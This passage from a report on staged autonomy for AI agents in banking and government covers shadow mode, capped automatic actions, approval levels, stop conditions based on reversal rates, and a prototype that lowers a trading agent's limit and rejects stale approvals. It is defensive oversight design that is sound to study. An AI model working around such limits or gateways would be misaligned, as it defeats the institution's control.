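Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent this way at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have been liable for the missed matches if it had relied on the agent. Even 27 cases without a mistake would have been weak evidence of reliability, since an agent with a true error rate of about 10% could achieve the same result.

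Tests with invented cases can cover rare situations sooner, but they also leave gaps. In Tuan and Sanyal's experiments, the best method of generating test scenarios covered 48% of 125 legal requirements, below the 95% they propose as the standard for a certificate.

Shadow mode also can't test recourse, because nobody has anything to contest. In the next stage, the software recommends and a person approves each action. After that comes a small, tightly capped number of automatic actions, as when HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at 50 a week. In Canada, a pilot that affects real people has to comply with the directive just as a full launch does.

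Before each increase, the institution should check whether it has enough evidence to rule out a bad result. Suppose a bank will raise its cap on one-day holds only if fewer than half of them are wrongful. It investigates 50 holds picked at random and finds that 40% were wrongful. The true share could be from about 26% to 54%, so the bank should wait. If it finds the same 40% in a sample of 200, the range is about 33% to 47%, so it can raise the cap. The bank should also check that its staff kept up with the existing volume of appeals, because a higher cap will send the same staff more of them.

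Someone outside the team that benefits from a higher limit should approve it. Canada's draft amendments require approval from an assistant deputy minister for Levels I and II, from the department's most senior official for Level III, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for Level IV. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest get a quick review, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and the highest can need testing and a review by the staff responsible for the company's overall IT design. MSD is also building a system to enforce its rules while agents run, and won't enable higher levels of autonomy until that system is in place.

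### Which changes need approval

An institution can exceed its limit without formally raising it, by changing the software or using the software on different people. The Government of Canada requires a new assessment when a department upgrades what the software can analyse, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. A fraud detector, for example, is less precise in a group where fraud is rarer, even if the software is unchanged.

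Canada doesn't require a new assessment for routine maintenance, for security patches, or for retraining that has no significant effect on what the system can do. That exemption spares institutions paperwork reasonably enough, but relying on it for thresholds is risky because retraining can shift the scores, so that a cut-off of 0.90 stops twice as many payments as before. After every retraining, a bank should recheck its calibration and the number of payments it stops each day, even if it keeps the same approval.

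Removing a safeguard should count as a change too. When HMRC moved its payroll check to the end of its enquiries, many more eligible parents lost their payments, even though HMRC had changed no software. Under the weakest-condition rule, dropping that check would have lowered the verification grade and reduced what staff or software could do until HMRC found a replacement.

### When to stop

The institution should decide before launch which results will make it stop automatic action, because a team meeting its savings target will be reluctant to stop later. The most useful measures are the reversal rate (the share of actions the institution later undoes) and the time people wait for an appeal. The institution should count reversals that follow random audits as well as appeals.

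A bank needs both measures because it can tolerate many mistaken freezes if it lifts them the same day, and long delays if it makes few mistakes. The table uses the earlier figures, in which a wrongful freeze costs £60 a day and a correct one saves £2,000, and assumes that wrongful freezes do no lasting damage.

| Share of freezes that are correct | Average release time at which freezing is no better than doing nothing |
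|---|---|
| 40% | 22 days |
| 31% | 15 days |
| 20% | 8 days |
| 10% | 4 days |

Suppose a bank takes nine days to unfreeze the accounts of honest customers, including those who never call. Freezing accounts is worthwhile when 31% of the freezes are correct, but not when that share falls to 20%. Staff who tracked only the release time would miss this drop. The bank could set its stop condition at half the release times in the table, to allow for the delay before an audit reveals the drop. If freezes also cause lasting damage, such as evictions, the bank needs to stop earlier.

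The period over which the bank measures also matters. If 10% of its payment holds are wrongful for 29 days and a faulty update raises the share to 90% on the 30th, the monthly average is still under 13%, assuming the same number of holds each day. The bank needs a daily limit to catch sudden faults and a monthly one to catch slow decline. The daily limit will sometimes make the bank suspend automatic holds because of chance variation in a small sample, and staff will then have to review payments for some hours.

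Software should be able to lower its own limit, but after a run of mistakes only a person should raise it again. The Government of Canada's draft amendments would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to correct problems. When the bank stops automatic freezes, it should also release or review every account it froze since the fault began, starting with the oldest.

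The bank doesn't always have to return to shadow mode. If the reversal rate rises only for new customers, it can require approval for freezes on their accounts and leave the rest unchanged. If it can't tell where the mistakes come from, it should return to the last stage at which the results were acceptable.

### When the evidence no longer applies

Stop conditions take effect only after mistakes have harmed some people. An institution can act sooner by lowering the limit as soon as the evidence for it becomes doubtful. The certificate Tuan and Sanyal propose expires after a set period and becomes invalid immediately if the agent's code or underlying model changes. They present these rules as design requirements and did not test them.

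Expiry and version checks miss changes outside the software. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is still valid from whether it still applies. For example, a bank's March test of its account-takeover detector remains an accurate record of that month. But if customers start using AI agents to access their accounts in June, the test no longer shows how often the detector is right, even though the software hasn't changed and the certificate doesn't expire for months.

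Shajari built a prototype that adjusts a trading agent's limit when its evidence stops applying, and tested it with a simulated broker. The agent's owner had capped each order at $30,000. The agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself in market conditions like those of its evaluation. When the test switched to an unfamiliar market condition, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice trades for a person to approve. The limit returned to $10,000 when the market returned to normal.

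People still had to choose how much to lower the limit. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could place real orders of up to $5,000 after the same change in the market. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the limit, as intended. This matters because staff will switch off a system that cuts the limit for every trivial change.

Another test covered outdated approvals. Each approval carries the version number of the limit in force when the agent received it, and a gateway compares that number with the current one before passing on an order. When the limit had fallen since the approval, the gateway rejected the order, and it never reached the simulated broker.

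These tests show that the mechanism works as programmed in one simulated setting. They don't show that software would recognise an unfamiliar market by itself, because the researcher set the market condition directly. They also didn't cover raising a limit in stages from a low start, or any field other than trading. For a bank, the hardest part is likely to be noticing that conditions have changed. It has to list in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, such as the mix of customers, the share who use agents and the time staff take to answer appeals, and then measure those things often enough to detect changes.

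The check on old approvals is easier to adopt. Suppose a bank's software approves a freeze at 10:00 and places it in a queue. At 10:01 the daily reversal rate passes its limit, and the bank suspends automatic freezes. Without a second check, the account system will freeze the customer's account at 10:02 under an approval the bank would no longer give. In Shajari's tests, the gateway made its comparison before the order reached the broker, so it would miss any change to the limit after it let the order through. The bank can avoid this problem by having the account system check the current limit in the same step that freezes the account.
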